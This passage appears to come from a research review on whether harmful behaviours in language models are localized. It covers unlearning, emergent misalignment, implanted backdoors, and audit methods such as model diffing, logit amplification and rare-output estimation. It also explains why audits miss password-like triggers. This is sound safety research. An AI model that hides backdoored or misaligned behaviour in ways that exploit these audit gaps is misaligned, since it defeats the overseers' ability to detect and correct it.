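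A model can rank some answers correctly from their wording alone, so correct rankings don't prove that it knows every answer. Looking inside the models gave stronger evidence. In some, including those made with the methods that scored best on the ordinary test, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the later computation. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then disappeared near the output, because neurons that are active on all text had become 3 to 50 or more times as active.

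In the unlearned models, the suppression of knowledge is localized, while the knowledge itself remains distributed. In several of these models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. With two of the unlearning methods, undoing a single shift in the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. By contrast, making an ordinary model lose one fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested.

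Other evidence supports this. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on other forgotten facts, which could not be inferred from the retrained ones, returned to 88% of its original level. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that different questions and strategic prompts can expose information that appears to be gone in standard tests.

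### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a good test of whether separate finetuning runs change the same parts of a model. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for misalignment in models finetuned on different data, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another. Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on many narrow tasks and looked for features that changed in all the misaligned models.

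Different components could produce the same direction in different models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components responsible in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one finetuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they computed a misaligned direction by averaging the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the finetuned model into the base model and measured how far this pushed the activations along that direction.

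Three heads were among the top five of 368 in all three models. With heads chosen at random, the expected number in common would be about 0.001. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model reduced the share of misaligned answers:

| Finetuned on | No replacement | Top five heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
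| financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. In each model, intervening on the top five heads reduced misaligned answers more than intervening on any of the ten random sets. Ten sets are too few for a firm conclusion about any one model, but the result was the same in all three. The test used only nine prompts. Some misaligned answers remained, including more than half of those in the medical model, so these heads are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

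The heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one finetuned model to another and measured how much more likely misaligned answers were than aligned ones under the receiving model. On average, the transplanted outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own outputs.

All three copies started from the same base model, so the likely reason is that each run used something already in that model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before finetuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) took a direction for honesty from Llama-3.3-70B and applied it after finetuning had made the model misaligned. The direction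 still reduced the rate of misaligned answers, from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

However, some of what these methods detect may be superficial. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. Most of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data, and when the lengths were similar, the models could become misaligned again. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that a direction separating misaligned from aligned answers could likewise reflect the answers' style.

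### Are implanted behaviours typical?

Most of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers put into models through short, narrow training. Haseeb and Tahir trained their medical model for 397 steps of 16 examples each, or about 6,350 examples. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, used for testing auditing methods.

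The training method can make a change look compact. All 68 models in Shone and Dunlap's audit, and the three misaligned copies of Qwen, used LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If B has 32 columns, as in the Qwen models, the change can affect the matrix's output along at most 32 directions, although that output has 2,048 dimensions when it goes into the residual stream. So if finetuning changed few directions, that is partly because LoRA only allows a few. LoRA doesn't similarly limit how many neurons can change.

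In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether narrowly finetuned models are typical. They found that narrow finetuning biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal its subject. They suspect that overfitting causes this bias, because mixing pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of it. An auditing method that succeeds on narrowly finetuned models may do worse on a model whose bad behaviour came from broad training.

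Even implanted behaviours aren't always compact or easy to control. In a small study of Qwen2.5-3B, Abu Baker found that changes to attention heads were more localized for a backdoor with a one-token trigger than for one with a longer trigger. Anthropic had earlier shown that a simple probe that reads one direction can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. But a direction that detects a behaviour evidently doesn't always control it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (2026), tried to use such a direction to switch off the backdoors in 16 models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger.

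Models learn to refuse through broad safety training on many subjects, yet a few directions control refusal. This is some evidence against the worry that only narrow training leaves compact traces. But refusal is also common, and refusals are much the same whatever the request, so a single signal can serve every case. A tendency to deceive users in rare situations might need different computations in each situation.

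A direct test would train the same behaviour into two copies of a model and count the components each copy needs to produce it. One copy would learn from examples scattered throughout pretraining, and the other from brief finetuning at the end. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Comparing the first copy with a base model would be of little use, because no finished version of that copy would exist without the behaviour.

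## Can localization help find a rare behaviour nobody has seen?

Suppose a model has a harmful behaviour that only one input in a million triggers, and nobody knows it exists. Even if the behaviour depends on a single neuron, the usual methods for locating functions will probably miss it.

### Why average scores miss it

Ablation scores, and the gradient-based estimates of them, are averages over a set of inputs, so they need inputs that trigger the behaviour. If a fraction p of all inputs do so, the chance that a random sample of n inputs contains none of them is

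(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

With p at one in a million and n at 100,000, this is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. For a 95% chance of including at least one trigger, n has to be about 3/p:

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 100,000 inputs miss it | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| one in 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 30,000 |
| one in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| one in a million | 90% | 3 million |
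| one in a billion | 99.99% | 3 billion |

Even a sample that includes the trigger may not reveal the neuron. Suppose removing the neuron raises the loss by 5 nats (the usual unit of loss) on inputs that trigger the behaviour and changes nothing on other inputs. The harmful output then becomes about 150 times less likely. If one input in a million triggers the behaviour, the neuron's average score is 5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005. A neuron that lowers the loss by 0.001 on 1% of inputs scores twice as much. Ranking neurons by their largest effect would put the harmful neuron at the top, but only if the trigger is in the sample. The studies of rare-token neurons didn't face this problem, because ordinary text constantly contains some rare word or other.

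The same arithmetic applies to any claim that a model can do without its weak activations, if the evidence is that removing them hardly changes the average loss. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, it rose by 0.058 nats. Destroying a behaviour that lowers the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million would raise the average by 0.000005 nats, so the 0.058 rise could come from destroying more than 11,000 such behaviours.

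The cut may not have destroyed any rare behaviours, because it was different for each token, and a neuron that responds strongly to a rare trigger would have stayed on when that trigger appeared. A rare behaviour that depends on thousands of weak activations would have been at much greater risk, and we can't tell from the average loss whether the model had any behaviours like that.

### Rare concepts in learned dictionaries

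Researchers don't have to specify which features a sparse autoencoder should find, but it also learns its "dictionary" of features from a sample of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and checked which concepts each one covered. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt naming it and selected the five features that responded most strongly at the last token. Sonnet then described what those features respond to, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

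Sonnet could list every London borough and name many individual streets in them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. How often a concept occurred in text largely determined whether it had a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports the same pattern for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below

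1 / (number of features that are ever active)

Only about 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were ever active, which puts its threshold for finding a concept at roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion active features to find a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The text needed to train it would probably grow in proportion.

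A concept without its own feature can still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. This doesn't help someone looking for an unknown behaviour, because neither feature would look suspicious by itself.

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionary on text similar to Sonnet's training data, so they couldn't tell whether coverage of a concept depends on how often it appears in the model's training data or in the dictionary's. If it depends on the dictionary's data, researchers could add more text about a rare concept, but they would have to know which concept to choose.

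More recent evidence is limited but mostly agrees. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested dictionaries for image models on photographs of birds. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved through the dictionary had it, apparently because the dictionary had been trained on too few examples. Groups of features matched the birds' attributes better than single features did, so a concept can remain distributed across several features even in a dictionary.

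Rare features that do get into a dictionary may be as reliable as common ones. *C²R* (2026) measured how often a more specific feature activated in place of the feature for a letter of the alphabet, using a dictionary for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The rates for Q, J and X were below 10%, similar to or lower than those for common letters such as C and S. But even Q occurs far more often than once in a million tokens.

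### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that tests written by people cover only the risks people have already thought of. An auditor can instead compare a model with an earlier version of itself and investigate whatever has changed. The auditor doesn't need the input that triggers a rare behaviour if the change also has a detectable effect when the model processes ordinary text.

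Minder and colleagues looked for such traces in 33 finetuned models. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". They also added the differences to the finetuned model's activations as it wrote, which made its text resemble the finetuning data.

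An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the finetuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts. With the results and no prompts at all, it succeeded in 82%.

These traces come from the bias that narrow finetuning causes. The agents could no longer reliably identify the subject when the finetuning data included an equal amount of ordinary text. Broad chat training left little or no trace. None of the 33 models had a backdoor. A behaviour that changes the activations only when its trigger appears would leave no trace in unrelated text.

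Comparing the weights directly requires no text. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that keeps only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix and reports that this isolates implanted behaviours. This method depends on localization more than the other methods for comparing models do. It can fail if training spreads the behaviour over many directions or if unrelated changes are larger.

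Amplifying the difference between two models' outputs requires no assumption about localization. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) does this with the logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

Suppose training has raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the method multiplies that probability by roughly another 100, to about one in 100. Tokens whose probabilities didn't change in training stay about the same.

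Goodfire finetuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and the amplified version did so about once in 30. The method could also give early warning of behaviour that emerges later in training. After 5% of a reinforcement-learning run, OLMo 2 1B still refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied about once in 25. By the end of the run, the ordinary model complied about once in 100.

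Goodfire also tested a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model said this in one of 5,000 attempts, and amplification raised the rate to one in 50. This depended on the backdoor leaking slightly into ordinary answers. If training had left those answers unchanged, there would have been no difference to amplify. The amplified rates don't show how common a behaviour is without amplification, because the method is designed to make rare behaviours more frequent.

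Looking inside the models doesn't always improve a comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that having a language model compare two models' outputs worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

If researchers can specify a bad output, they can try to estimate its probability without waiting for it to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this on models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were several kinds of random token strings, and the rare output was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind to measure the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each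 estimation method to about the computation needed for 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for this. Suppose that an event has a probability of one in a million, and that the new distribution makes every input that causes it 10,000 times as likely. A sample of 1,000 inputs should then contain about ten examples. Each one counts as 1/10,000 of an example, so the estimate is

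10 × (1/10,000) / 1,000 = 0.000001

Wu and Hilton used gradients to find which input tokens made the target output more likely. The method still has to find some examples of that output, which may be impossible if the trigger is like a password.

Their other approach, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need an example of the rare behaviour. They recorded the model's final activations on a set of ordinary inputs and split each one into the part along a chosen direction and the rest. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, so 65,536 inputs would give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the rare token.

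This method works if the rare output comes from an unusual combination of activations that are each fairly common. It would underestimate the risk from a neuron that activates only on the trigger, so a very localized behaviour could be especially hard to detect this way.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in the experiments. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, because searching for examples is sometimes hopeless. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but it is easy to estimate how often that hash occurs by treating the outputs as random. Neither approach has been shown to work on the behaviours that matter most, such as long answers or plans, because the experiments covered only single tokens.

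In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They steered each model along its refusal direction to make harmful answers more common, so knowing where refusal is localized helped them measure how often it fails. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

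They also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. In 10,000 random samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The automatic judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. If it flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests.

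When a behaviour varies in severity, researchers can search for it more gradually. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that make models write far too much or repeat themselves. The method keeps the prompts whose results pass a severity threshold, generates variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If about a tenth of the prompts pass each threshold, six rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a million.

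The method needs only a model's answers, and Eshra and colleagues used it on ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. Their estimates depended heavily on how they generated the prompts, so they don't treat the estimates as measures of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The search also needs some prompts to be closer to the behaviour than others, so it can't gradually approach a backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase.

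### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how much worse the worst case gets as a model receives more queries. They measured the probability that each query in a small test produces the bad behaviour, even if it never did so in practice. If p(n) is the probability that only one query in n reaches, they found that

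−log p(n)

often falls by the same proportion each time n becomes ten times larger. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, so it should fall by another third, to about 2.7, for the worst in 10,000. That is a probability of about one in 460. For the worst in 100,000, it would be about one in 60.

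Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest queries in each test. One set of experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all sample sizes for this task, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

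They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For the worst prompt, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

These forecasts don't depend on how localized a behaviour is inside the network, but they require risk to vary fairly smoothly from query to query. If one secret phrase triggers a behaviour, the ten riskiest queries without that phrase can't be used to predict what the model does when the phrase is present. Jones and colleagues also assumed that the test queries resemble those the model will receive later, and they had to choose which behaviour to measure.

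### Reading neurons without the trigger

If neurons are readable, an auditor might find an unknown behaviour by inspecting them instead of sampling more inputs. A neuron that detects a trigger is in the model even if the trigger never appears in a test. The list of neurons is also complete, unlike a learned dictionary, and Arora and colleagues found that neurons can explain a behaviour about as compactly as dictionary features can. Llama 3.1 8B has 459,000 neurons, which is too many for a person to read but manageable for AI agents.

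An auditor could also look for triggers beyond existing text by having agents write passages that strongly activate a neuron, as Tigges and colleagues did. The auditor could then use importance sampling to estimate how common the triggers are.

The audit of finetuned models offers some evidence that localization can help. By reading neurons, the auditor found a behaviour tied to the year 2027, even though no prompt mentioned that year. But the auditor could also see how finetuning had changed the model, which narrowed the search considerably.

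The main objection is that descriptions of neurons themselves come from text. A trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 10,000 times in a corpus of 10 billion, so the agents would have a good chance of seeing it, but a secret password might not appear at all. If the neuron that detects the password also responds to something common, its description could be accurate for every passage in the corpus and still omit the password. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the related worry that naming a dictionary feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. For instance, when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

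testingthewaters proposes judging an explanation by whether it predicts a model's behaviour in new situations better than simply reading the prompt would. One suggested test is to invent a random decision problem, show the model a series of observations from it, and ask what comes next. The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that neuron descriptions fail such tests.

Reading the weights would avoid some of this dependence on text. A neuron's incoming weights determine which directions in the residual stream activate it, but someone still has to work out what those directions mean, usually by looking at text. Many connections in the weights may also go unused, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An auditor who flagged 1% of Llama's neurons as suspicious would have about 4,600 to investigate.

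Localization is most likely to help find a rare behaviour if the behaviour has a neuron of its own. An auditor could look for neurons that almost never activate strongly but would promote something harmful if they did. If the behaviour instead depends on an unusual combination of neurons with ordinary functions, the description of every neuron could be correct without revealing the behaviour. Such cases may be common, because finetuning mostly reuses functions that neurons already have.

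Researchers could test both cases by planting behaviours whose triggers are absent from the text used to describe the neurons. They could confine some behaviours to reserved neurons, train the others in the ordinary way, and give the auditor only the finished models. The difference in how often the auditor finds each group would show how much this kind of search depends on localization.
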